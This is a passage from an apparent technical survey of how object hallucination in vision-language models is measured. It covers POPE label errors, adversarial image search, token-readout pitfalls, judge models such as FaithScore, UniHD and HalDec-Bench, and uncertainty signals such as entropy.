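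Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and tested 17 open models on both the original and revised versions. On the random split, the number of false positives almost doubled for most models. It rose from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B and from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B. The models' answers were the same, but the labels on about 140 of 1,500 questions (9.3%) had changed from "yes" to "no". A "yes" to the supposed laptop, for example, had counted as a true positive and now counted as a false positive. On the adversarial split, false positives fell slightly because some answers no longer counted as errors after the corrections.

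The ranking by F1, averaged over the three splits, changed a good deal:

| Model | F1, POPE labels (rank) | F1, corrected labels (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 (2) | 94.1 (3) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth although its score rose, because the other models gained more. It answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, which earned it points wherever the original "yes" label was wrong. The 78B version answered "yes" to 44% and lost points under the original labels when it correctly answered "no" about objects that weren't there.

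These results suggest that POPE is saturated, meaning that good models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. On the original random split, InternVL2.5-78B made only 12 false positives in 1,500 questions. The roughly 140 wrong "yes" labels far outnumber such errors, so they can determine the ranking. All 17 models were within 4.4 points of each other on the original labels. Better labels make the scores fairer without making the questions harder, and many models still get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right.

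### Searching for images that cause false positives

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, made the task harder by searching billions of web images for those that lead a model to see an absent object. Their search has four steps:

1. **Write queries.** For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. One version of the method, DASH-LLM, searches with these descriptions.
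2. **Make misleading images.** A second version, DASH-OPT, turns each description into an image and adjusts the input of the image generator to minimize −log p(yes) − log(1 − d). Here p(yes) is the probability that the VLM answers "yes" to a question about the object, and d is an object detector's confidence that the object is there. The sum is small when the VLM sees the object and the detector does not.
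3. **Find real images.** For each description or generated image, the program retrieves the 20 most similar web images. It keeps those where the VLM says "yes" and the detector, set to be very sensitive, finds nothing.
4. **Look for a pattern.** It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each image it kept, applies the same filter, and groups similar images into clusters. A cluster shows that the error is systematic and not an accident of one photograph.

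For 380 objects and three VLMs, this produced more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. Some of the associations are easy to understand. PaliGemma, a small open model, hallucinated a cello in pictures of sheet music and a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) on empty mountainsides. Others are less obvious, such as a leopard in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest this may be because some beads, called "leopard beads", have a leopard pattern.

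The detector sometimes misses an object, so Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each object by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. They also checked 137 cases in which PaliGemma had hallucinated according to POPE. The object was present in 25.5% of these and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so almost half of the supposed hallucinations were doubtful.

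They then built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and had two people verify them. It has 1,341 images without the object in question and about as many with it. Three other open models correctly denied absent objects 96.0% of the time on POPE but only 48.6% of the time on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini did so 76.7% of the time on DASH-B. Because the images were selected for fooling models, these figures don't estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. They show that models with near-perfect POPE scores can still make many systematic errors that POPE doesn't detect.

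### Reading yes and no from token probabilities

Even with perfect labels, the score depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. The evaluator can let the model write a response and search it for "yes" or "no", or compare the logits of the "yes" and "no" tokens at the start of the answer. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

The second way is risky because a vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same word. LLaVA-1.5 has four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", which differ in whether they have a capital letter and a leading space. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, an audit from October 2026, Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE questions. The model always began its answer with a capitalized form with a leading space, so a readout that compares only the lower-case forms without a space compares two tokens that the model never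 generated.

On the adversarial split, the model answered "No" 1,644 times, and the two-token readout counted 924 of these answers as "yes". Of the 924, 660 were correct denials that became false positives, and 264 were wrong denials that became true positives.

| Readout | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tokens | 1,174 | 182 | 326 | 86.6% | 78.3% | 82.21 |
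| Two tokens | 1,438 | 842 | 62 | 63.1% | 95.9% | 76.08 |

The readout alone changed F1 by 6.13 points. It also raised the share of "yes" answers from 45% to 76%, so a reader would conclude that the model has a strong yes-bias when it has none. The F1 difference was 5.37 points on the popular split and 3.16 on the random one.

Jayakumar and Thilak then tested four more VLMs. The same token number can refer to different words in different models' vocabularies, so the eight numbers from LLaVA-1.5 gave an F1 of zero on two of these models. Looking up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary gave F1 scores between 80 and 92 on every model and split. Searching the text for "yes" or "no" gave results that agreed with these scores on three of the four models. On InstructBLIP, the search gave 66.67, the score for always saying "yes", because the searched text did not begin with the answer.

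The effect on published results is unknown. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers on reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and five of them reported an adversarial gain smaller than 6.13 points. None of the six states its readout. Their baselines for the same unmodified model ranged from 73.54 to 82.07, but prompts and numerical precision can also cause such differences. The audit ran the main model in a compressed 4-bit version, so its score of 82.21 is not a corrected baseline for the other papers. A gain is still informative if the paper measured both scores the same way. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend logging the token the model generates for each question and publishing the individual answers so that others can check the results.

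### Why a model gives the wrong answer

A wrong "no" may mean that the model failed to detect the object or that something in the prompt caused it to reject a correct answer. POPE counts both as the same error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate them in *DO-Bench*, using 124 generated scenes. Each scene contains an object that is unusual for the setting and lacks a typical one, which they removed by editing the image.

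Each scene has ten test items. In eight of them the image shows the full scene, and the question about the present or absent object comes either alone or after a statement that contradicts the image with growing confidence, such as "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that the object isn't there. In the other two items the question is neutral, but the image is cropped to the present object and its surroundings or to the object alone. Two scores summarize the results:

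- **PerceptionAbility** is 100 minus the average percentage of cropped images in which the model denies the object.
- **PriorRobust** is 100 minus the average error rate for present and absent objects as the pressure rises, calculated from the area under the error curves.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
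| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP confirms the cropped object about as often as GPT-5.2 does, but it changes its answer after almost any contradiction. Greater size does not always help, since PriorRobust was slightly lower for Qwen2.5-VL-72B than for the 32B version. Cropping and pressure had largely separate effects. In the InternVL2.5 family, cropping reduced wrong denials at every level of pressure, and pressure increased them in every crop.

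Yes-bias inflates PerceptionAbility scores because the cropped images all contain the object. A program that always answers "yes" would score 100 on PerceptionAbility and 50 on PriorRobust, where InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 score well below 50. The "prior" in these tests is a false statement by the user, not the language prior behind many caption errors, so a low score shows that the model follows the prompt. Most of the images are synthetic, but Wang and colleagues found the same trends on 50 real photographs.

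POPEv2 hides an object in the image instead of changing the prompt. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many VLMs were trained on, and covered one object in each with a black patch. They asked models whether the object was present, with and without the patch. When the object was covered, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" only 49.0% of the time. For Qwen2-VL, the rate fell as model size increased, from 94.2% for the 2B version to 77.8% for 7B and 64.2% for 72B.

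Some of these errors may be reasonable guesses. If two people are looking at a laptop-sized black patch on a table, a laptop is a sensible inference, though "yes" is still wrong as a report of what is visible. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's hidden states as input, to predict whether an object was visible. A probe on the last layer was right for 94.9% of the covered images, while the model's own answers were right for 80.8%. The hidden states therefore contained information that the output layer, which converts them into token probabilities, didn't fully use.

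Retraining only the output layer, about 2% of the parameters, raised the share of covered objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied from 49.0% to 84.2%. It also lowered the share of the model's captions with a hallucinated object from 46.7% to 34.7%, so errors in polling and captioning have at least one cause in common.

### Questions about several images

Polling becomes much harder when the model has to combine information from several photographs. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, by Min, Kim and colleagues, presents MIOH, a benchmark of 3,484 multiple-choice questions about objects, counts, attributes and positions. Some questions are about the whole set ("Is there a surfboard in any of these images?"), some require a comparison, and others require choosing the image that fits a description.

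The 29 models averaged 36.1%. The best were Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.4% and GPT-5 at 63.1%, both since replaced by newer models. On questions about whether an object exists, average accuracy was 62.4% for easy images, about 52% for images with misleading surroundings or with small or hidden objects, and 30.0% with eight images. GPT-5 fell from 91.4% on the easy questions to 55.3% with eight images. Overlooking an object or picking the wrong image also counts as an error, so the error rate is not a hallucination rate.

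Min and colleagues also compared asking one question about all the images with asking a separate question about each. Separate questions gave better results for every model they compared, even though errors can add up. For example, a model that is right about each image 95% of the time is right about all eight only 66% of the time. This suggests that models often recognize an object in a single image but miss it when they process the images together. Polling one image at a time is therefore safer in practice.

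### Whether polling predicts what a model writes

Polling is much easier to score than a free description. In 2023, Li and colleagues checked whether the two agreed and found almost perfect agreement. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects in the polls, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, of which five appeared. But the captions mentioned only 664 and 1,034 objects in total, respectively. If they cover the 500 POPE images, that is one or two objects per photograph, and captions this short rarely mention more than the obvious objects.

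Kaul and colleagues tested the same question with long descriptions. They asked 11 VLMs to describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. Three language models then read each description, without seeing the image, and answered three versions of a question about whether, according to the description, a given object was in the image. Their benchmark, THRONE, counts a verdict only if all nine answers agree, and compares it with COCO's labels. Its main score combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision.

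The models' ranking on THRONE had a Spearman correlation of only 0.2 with their ranking on POPE, and 0.4 with their ranking on POPE-C, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is weak evidence because only 11 models were compared. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.45 to 0.7 for the correlation with POPE, so a fairly strong relation remains possible. THRONE's score is also higher for models that mention more of the objects in the image, which is separate from hallucination. Still, the result doesn't support using a POPE ranking to choose a model for writing descriptions.

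Individual models provide clearer evidence. The early LLaVA model that said "yes" to almost everything had a precision of 7.7% for its yes-or-no answers on POPE-C, but 80.5% of the objects in its descriptions were correct. When Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before answering, its precision on THRONE, averaged over categories, rose from 69.9% to 86.1%, but its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7.

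A model can also answer yes-or-no questions correctly but hallucinate objects when it describes the same image. For a photograph of a fruit stall with bananas, one model correctly answered that there was no apple and no orange. When asked to describe the photograph, it wrote that apples and oranges were on display and gave their positions.

### How a model can deny a dog and still write one

A model can write "dog" in a caption without determining whether the image contains one, because "dog" only has to be more probable than each alternative for the next word. In a poll, the question already names the dog, and the model must choose between "yes" and "no".

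Suppose the model is asked whether there is a dog in the photograph of the woman and the tray. It assigns 85% to "No" and 15% to "Yes", so it correctly answers "No". When writing a caption, it describes the woman and the objects on the tray, then begins a new sentence with "A". The probability is now spread over thousands of possible words. "Dog" might get 15%, "chair" 12%, "small" 10% and every other word less. If the system picks the most probable token, it writes "dog". These numbers are invented, and the two 15% values needn't be equal in a real model, but they show that an expectation too weak to produce a "Yes" can still put an object in a caption.

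The earlier words matter too. A poll's prompt directs the model to evidence for or against one object, whereas the text so far in a caption leads the model to produce another noun, and the language prior favours one that fits the scene. Li and colleagues found this pattern in the logits during captioning. In an image of a remote control, a bed and a person, absent objects that often accompany a remote, such as a TV or a laptop, had higher logits than unrelated absent objects.

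This also explains why the agreement in short captions doesn't hold in long ones. A model can end a short caption after the woman and the tray, but to write a detailed description it has to keep naming things after it has mentioned all the obvious objects.

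## Judging whole sentences and single claims with a second model, from 2023

In the caption of the woman and the tray, CHAIR and POPE can detect the hallucinated dog but not the red apron or the second bowl. A longer object list wouldn't help, since the woman does wear an apron and there is a bowl on the tray. Detecting these errors requires checking everything a sentence states against the image, including colours, numbers and positions.

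Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used a second model to check whole sentences and single claims for hallucinations. This judge model receives the image and a piece of text, without any labels for the image, and decides whether they match.

### Similarity between a sentence and an image

The simplest judge measures how similar an image and a text are. CLIP, a model from 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. It learned from image-caption pairs to produce similar vectors for an image and a text that belong together. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which increases as their directions get closer.

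CLIPScore represents the whole sentence with a single vector, so one wrong noun among several correct ones barely changes the score. *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (Oh and Hwang, 2025) shows a photograph for which the correct caption, describing a lady and two children with a tennis racquet, scored lower than one that added a car and a chair. In the paper's test set, OHD-Caps, each image has several captions, one of which is free of hallucinations. CLIPScore picked that caption for only 22.6% of the COCO images.

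Their alternative, F-CLIPScore, also scores each noun separately and takes the average:

F-CLIPScore(s) = [CLIPScore(s) + CLIPScore(n₁) + … + CLIPScore(n_N)] / (N + 1)

Here s is the sentence and n₁ to n_N are its N nouns. Suppose "A dog sits under a chair" scores 0.24, "chair" 0.23 and "dog" 0.16. The average is 0.21, lowered by the score for the absent dog. On the COCO part of OHD-Caps, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 62.2% without training. Plain CLIPScore reached 84.0% after Oh and Hwang trained CLIP on captions of this kind.

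Scoring nouns doesn't detect the errors about the red apron or the second bowl, because "apron" and "bowls" both match the image. It also penalizes the correct sentence about the cake. The version published in 2026, *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, adds that the tests mainly involve choosing between given captions rather than writing new ones.

Oh and Hwang also used the score to filter training data. A VLM trained on the best-scoring 70% of the data had a POPE accuracy of 55.5%, versus 50.6% for one trained on all of it. This is weak evidence that filtering helps, because always answering "yes" gives 50%, and the four other filtering levels they tried gave between 50.1% and 51.8%.

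### A classifier trained on labelled descriptions

A judge can instead learn from examples that people have labelled. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had InstructBLIP write four detailed descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators then marked segments of the text, often shorter than a sentence, with one of four labels:

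- **Accurate**: the objects exist, and the text describes them and their relationships correctly.
- **Inaccurate**: an object is absent or wrongly described, or an interpretation is implausible.
- **Analysis**: a subjective comment or interpretation, such as a remark on the vibrancy of urban life.
- **Unsure**: the annotator could not decide.

Unmarked words count as accurate. The resulting dataset, M-HalDetect, has 16,000 descriptions, and about 30% of their text is hallucinated. InstructBLIP's low CHAIR scores came from much shorter captions and covered only objects.

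To build the classifier, Gunjal and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP's final layer with one that outputs labels instead of words. The model reads the image and the description once and assigns a label at the end of each segment or sentence. In the sentence version, a sentence is labeled inaccurate if any of its segments is inaccurate or unsure. The table shows accuracy on photographs not used in training. When there are only two labels, text labeled "analysis" counts as accurate.

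| Unit | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Segment | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The segment version looks better, but it needs people to mark where each segment ends, so it can't run on new text by itself.

A classifier that gets one sentence in five wrong can still be good enough to choose between whole descriptions, though it is a poor guide to any single sentence. Gunjal and colleagues generated 64 descriptions per image with InstructBLIP and kept the one the classifier scored best. On 50 new images, human annotators found that the share of truthful content rose from 71% to 87%. Choosing among 16 descriptions by mPLUG-Owl raised its share from 48% to 71%, so the classifier, which had learned from InstructBLIP's errors, also worked on another model. The gain for LLaVA was small (81% to 83%).

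### Splitting a caption into claims

A label for a sentence doesn't show which part of it is wrong. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, therefore check one claim at a time, in four steps:

1. A language model, ChatGPT, labels each part of the text as descriptive or analytical and drops the analytical parts.
2. ChatGPT splits the rest into claims about objects, counts, colours, relations and other properties.
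3. A VLM receives the image and one claim, and returns 1 if the image supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The score is the average over all claims.

For claims c₁ to cₙ and an image I, with s as the verdict from the third step, the formula is:

FaithScore = [s(c₁, I) + … + s(cₙ, I)] / n

There is also a sentence-level version, 1 − S_h/S, where S is the number of descriptive sentences and S_h is the number that contain a hallucination. (Jing and colleagues split the text at every punctuation mark, so some of their "sentences" are only clauses.)

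With a perfect verifier, the example caption gives this result:

| Sentence | Claims | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in a red apron stands by the window. | 4 | The apron is red |
| Two bowls and a knife lie on the tray. | 3 | There are two bowls |
| A dog sits under a chair. | 2 | There is a dog |
| The tray has room for a cake. | 1 | None |

Seven of the ten claims are true, so the FaithScore is 0.70, while the sentence-level score is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The first step affects the scores here too. If ChatGPT treats the remark about the cake as analysis and drops it, they become 6/9 (0.67) and 0. The same problem arises in reasoning traces, which mix observations with inferences.

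Each step makes mistakes. ChatGPT separated descriptive from analytical text correctly 90.7% of the time. The verifier's accuracy ranged from 67.2% with the original LLaVA to 85.1% with LLaVA-1.5, which Jing and colleagues then used.

FaithScore's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for CLIPScore and 0.17 for CHAIR. But the comparison favours FaithScore, because the human ratings are a coarse version of the quantity that FaithScore estimates. Annotators marked the false claims among those ChatGPT had produced, then used the share of false claims to give a rating from 1 to 5.

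Like CHAIR, FaithScore gives higher scores to short answers. InstructBLIP scored 0.895 on answers that mentioned one object and 0.662 on answers that mentioned ten. Jing and colleagues recommend reporting the average answer length along with the score.

### How one false claim affects a sentence

Suppose the caption's first sentence had contained more claims: "A woman in a red apron stands by the window, next to a chair." Only the colour is wrong among its five claims, so the claim score is 80%, but the sentence counts as false.

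Models can therefore rank differently on the two scores, as they did on 1,000 COCO images with questions and requests for descriptions:

| Model | Claim score (rank) | Sentence score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.857 (1) | 0.771 (1) |
| LLaVA | 0.836 (2) | 0.704 (4) |
| InstructBLIP | 0.809 (3) | 0.724 (3) |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.717 (4) | 0.729 (2) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.571 (5) | 0.648 (5) |
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.534 (6) | 0.486 (6) |

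mPLUG-Owl made a higher share of false claims than LLaVA, but its false claims were probably clustered in fewer sentences. LLaVA-1.5 ranked first, but this result is hard to interpret because it was also the verifier.

The verifier's errors also add up over a sentence. If it wrongly rejects 15% of true claims, independently of one another, it will flag 56% of sentences that contain five true claims. In practice its errors aren't independent and many sentences have fewer claims, so the effect is smaller.

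*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UniHD, a detector that treats a segment of text as hallucinated if it flags any claim in it. Judging whole segments therefore catches a larger share of errors than judging single claims, but also raises more false alarms. When run with GPT-4V on text about images, UniHD caught 85.3% of false claims and 91.0% of segments containing a false claim, but it also wrongly flagged 22.3% of true claims and 29.2% of correct segments.

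### Checking claims with tools

UniHD gives the judge evidence from other programs before it decides. For each claim, a VLM first writes a query for every tool that might help, or "none" if a tool isn't needed:

- **Objects**: Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any object name, returns the location of each match.
- **Attributes**: the VLM itself answers a question such as "What colour is the apron?"
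- **Text in the image**: a text reader returns the words it finds and their positions.
- **Facts**: a web search returns short extracts from the top results.

The VLM then receives the image, the claims and the evidence, and gives a verdict and a reason for each claim. Grounding DINO should find no dog when checking the claim about a dog under the chair. The judge depends on its own answer about the apron's colour.

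To test UniHD, Chen, Wang and colleagues built MHaluBench from 200 captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 generated images. The captions and answers came from three open VLMs. The table shows macro-F1 on the captions and answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hallucinated claims and the F1 for correct ones.

| Method | Gemini | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62.3 | 75.0 |
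| Judge with two worked examples | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| UniHD | 77.4 | 81.6 |

The tools added about 2.5 points for each model, less than the worked examples had added. They helped most with text in images and with facts, and hardly at all with attributes, for which there was no separate tool. Some failures occurred because a tool returned wrong evidence, and others because GPT-4V kept to a wrong verdict despite correct evidence. The test used text already split into claims, so it didn't measure errors from splitting.

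*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach. Grounding DINO checks objects, three VLMs vote on other claims, and GPT-5.2 makes the final decision. On image descriptions, the system reached a macro-F1 of 83.0, compared with 78.9 for UniHD run with GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 made the final decision instead, the system's score fell to 78.4, so the whole improvement may come from the stronger final judge.

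Splitting the text into claims mattered more than voting. Macro-F1 fell by 7.9 points without the split and by 5.3 without the vote. Part of the first drop probably comes from the test's design, since one verdict on a whole description can't be right for both its true and false claims. Across images, video and audio, Yang and colleagues found object errors the easiest to detect, followed by attribute, event and relation errors.

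### HalDec-Bench

MHaluBench contains errors by weak models from 2023, and M-HalDetect contains only errors by InstructBLIP. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected captions from ten VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The images come from COCO, CC12M (a large collection of web images) and five text-to-image generators. The benchmark has about 104,300 labelled sentences, of which 16,800 are incorrect.

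Annotators labelled each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, and the benchmark leaves out the unknown ones. For incorrect sentences, they also marked the false segment and gave it an error type. Apart from "other", the eight types are object, attribute, number, text, relation, location, direction and illusion. Direction covers which way something faces, and illusion covers things that aren't in the image. In the example caption, the red apron would be an attribute error, the two bowls a number error and the dog an illusion. Attribute errors were the most common type for many of the VLMs.

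The error rate varied widely by captioning model. ShareGPT, an open captioning model from 2023, made an error in 26.6% of its sentences, compared with 14.8% for Llama-4, 8.2% for GPT-4o, 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.5% for GPT-5.

Saito and colleagues tested a VLM as a detector by giving it the image and one sentence at a time and asking for a correctness score from 0 to 100. The table shows the AUROC for some detectors (rows) on captions by different models (columns). The average covers eight captioning models.

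| Detector | ShareGPT | Llama-4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Llama-4-400B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| TripletCLIP | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

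TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to capture how the parts of a sentence fit together, was barely better than guessing. The best VLMs did well on captions by weaker models, but errors by stronger models were much harder to find. None of the 21 detectors scored above 0.62 on captions by Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. They may be better detectors, but the errors in their own captions may also be harder to detect.

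The scores for the strongest captioning models are less certain than the others. Only about 190 of the labelled sentences by Gemini 3 Pro are incorrect, so small differences in that column mean little. Saito and colleagues also rechecked 539 sentences from various models and found that 97% of the labels were correct. When only 7.6% of sentences are false, even a 3% labelling error rate could account for a sizeable share of the supposed errors and lower every detector's score.

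The same detectors score higher on older tests. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.95 on FOIL, where the errors are swapped objects, and 0.85 on M-HalDetect, but only 0.70 on the captions by GPT-4o. Scores on general tests of visual reasoning don't reliably predict how well a model detects hallucinations either. Qwen3-VL-235B beats Llama-4 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, but is the weaker detector.

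### Systematic errors by the detectors

Wrong directions and wrong numbers were especially hard to detect. The detectors often gave high scores to sentences that contained them, such as the sentence about two bowls.

They also scored sentences from the beginning of a caption higher than later ones, whether or not they were correct. They received each sentence separately, without its position, so the difference must come from the wording. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences tend to be general overviews, which are common in training data. Opening sentences do contain fewer errors, which partly justifies their higher scores.

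The language prior may mislead the judging model as well as the model that wrote the text. Llama-4-400B assigned a higher probability to incorrect sentences than to correct ones even when Saito and colleagues paired them with a random image, which means the incorrect sentences were more plausible as text. Llama-4-400B still had an AUROC of 0.81 on ShareGPT's captions, so it didn't judge by plausibility alone.

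Finding the wrong words was harder than finding the wrong sentence. Even when Llama-4-400B was told that a sentence contained an error, only 24.2% of the segments it marked overlapped sufficiently with the human marking. Datasets with word-level labels, such as *HalLoc*, are meant for training detectors to find the wrong words.

When Llama-4-109B explained its reasoning before giving a score, its AUROC rose on most captions, by up to 0.04, but the results for GPT-4.1-mini were mixed. Averaging ten such scores from Llama-4 raised its AUROC by another 0.02 to 0.04. Showing the detector the preceding sentences did not clearly help.

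### Whether the judge shares the writer's errors

A judge model can hallucinate too. Jing and colleagues argue that checking one claim leaves less room for hallucination than writing a description, because it requires only a short answer. Their results support this only for good verifiers. LLaVA-1.5 judged 85% of claims correctly, but the original LLaVA, which answered "yes" to almost everything on POPE, judged only 67% correctly.

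A more serious problem is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the caption. In HalDec-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro was the best or nearly the best detector on captions by every other model, but only average on its own captions. GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own incorrect sentences than to Llama-4's. If a model misreads an image when writing, it will probably misread it again when checking, so a VLM should not be the only judge of its own captions.

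Using a different model as the judge helps, and combining several judges helps more. Averaging the scores of Llama-4-109B and GPT-5-mini raised the AUROC on GPT-4o's captions to 0.74, from 0.70 for the better of the two alone. On Gemini 3 Pro's captions, the gain was less than 0.02. Yang and colleagues point out that a vote can't correct an error that all the judges make. Current VLMs seem to overlook many of the same details.

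Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, combined five judges based on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to mark hallucinated text in VLM answers. They kept a mark if at least two judges agreed on it. Their system ranked first in three of the four languages in a competition on this task. The competition drew 27 teams, according to Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*.

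The judges' disagreements partly matched those of people. On average, 0.11 of the three human annotators marked text that no judge had marked, and 2.07 marked text that all five judges had marked. Depending on the language, 80% to 86% of the hallucinated text was marked by only one annotator. So some of a judge's apparent mistakes are cases on which people also disagree.

Several benchmarks leave out unclear cases. HalDec-Bench excludes sentences labelled "unknown", and Yang and colleagues removed 24.3% of their samples because the annotators disagreed. These benchmarks therefore test judges on the clearer cases, and a judge will probably do worse on ordinary captions.

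### The cost of a second model

Every judge adds computation. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each one adds per sample, averaged over several kinds of task. The last column shows the macro-F1 on image descriptions.

| Method | Model calls | Time | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 1 | 3 s | $0.02 | 76.9 |
| UniHD with GPT-4.1 | 4–6 | 12 s | $0.08 | 78.9 |
| OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 | 5–8 | 15 s | $0.12 | 83.0 |

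UniHD cost about four times as much as asking GPT-4.1 directly and scored two points higher. HalDec-Bench also suggests that spending on a stronger judge can help more than spending on tools. On captions by GPT-4o, UniHD had an AUROC of 0.63, while Llama-4-109B without tools had 0.68. These figures don't isolate the effect of the tools, since the judge inside UniHD may have been weaker.

Yang and colleagues trained a small verifier, with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the full system and send low-confidence claims to the larger models. Using the larger models for only 34.2% of samples cut the cost to about $0.05 and the time to about 6 seconds, with a macro-F1 of 80.5.

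Even a mediocre judge can be useful for cleaning a dataset. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4-109B scored highest, the share of false sentences fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. Discarding the other 80% is acceptable when building a training set, but not when someone needs a description of a particular photograph.

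## Reading the model's own signals while it writes, from 2023

A judge model requires extra computation and may overlook the same details as the model that wrote the caption. Since 2023, researchers have looked for differences between real and hallucinated objects in the captioning model's own token probabilities, attention weights and hidden states. Such differences could let a detector flag hallucinated objects without a second model.

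The POPEv2 experiments give some reason to expect such a difference, since their probes showed that hidden states can contain information that never reaches the text. But as Chen, Yang and colleagues point out, these detectors seem to use the same signals that led to the hallucination. If the vision encoder represents a shadow as a dog, every later signal may be wrong in the same way.

### Uncertainty about the next word

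The simplest signal is the probability of the token that the model wrote. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is high when the token was improbable:

NLL(yₜ) = −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

LURE, a method from 2023 that rewrites captions, uses NLL as a warning sign. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the tokens w in the vocabulary, whichever one the system picks:

H(t) = −Σ_w p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

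It is zero when a single token has all the probability.

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, tested NLL and entropy on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for COCO photographs. The AUROC was 0.565 for NLL and 0.717 for entropy. One weakness is that both signals mix uncertainty about the image with uncertainty about the wording. After "Two bowls and a", the model may spread its probability over "knife", "small" and "wooden" even though the knife is in plain view.

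Another weakness is that a false word can be very probable. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, explain this with Bayes' rule. For an object o, an image I and the text so far c (the prompt and the earlier words):

log p(o | I, c) = log p(o | c) + log [p(I | o, c) / p(I | c)]

The term log p(o | c) is the language prior, and the last term is what the image adds. NLL reflects only their sum, so a word that fits the sentence well can have a low NLL even when the image gives it little support.

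Entropy works better when the wording is fixed. Wen, Chen and colleagues compared detectors on three VLMs in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026). Entropy's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.73 on captions, but 0.81 to 0.83 on POPE's yes-or-no questions. On InternVL-2.5-4B's answers to POPE, entropy beat every other method, including the one the paper proposes.

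### Disagreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy, a method from research on language models, removes differences in wording by comparing whole answers. The system samples several answers to the same question, and another model groups those with the same meaning. The score is the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_g p(g) · log p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose someone asks a model ten times what is under the chair, and it answers "a dog" or "a puppy" five times, "nothing" three times and "a bag" twice. The semantic entropy is 1.03; it would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing. VL-Uncertainty (2024) adapts the idea to VLMs by also blurring the image and rephrasing the question. These changes should not alter a well-founded answer.

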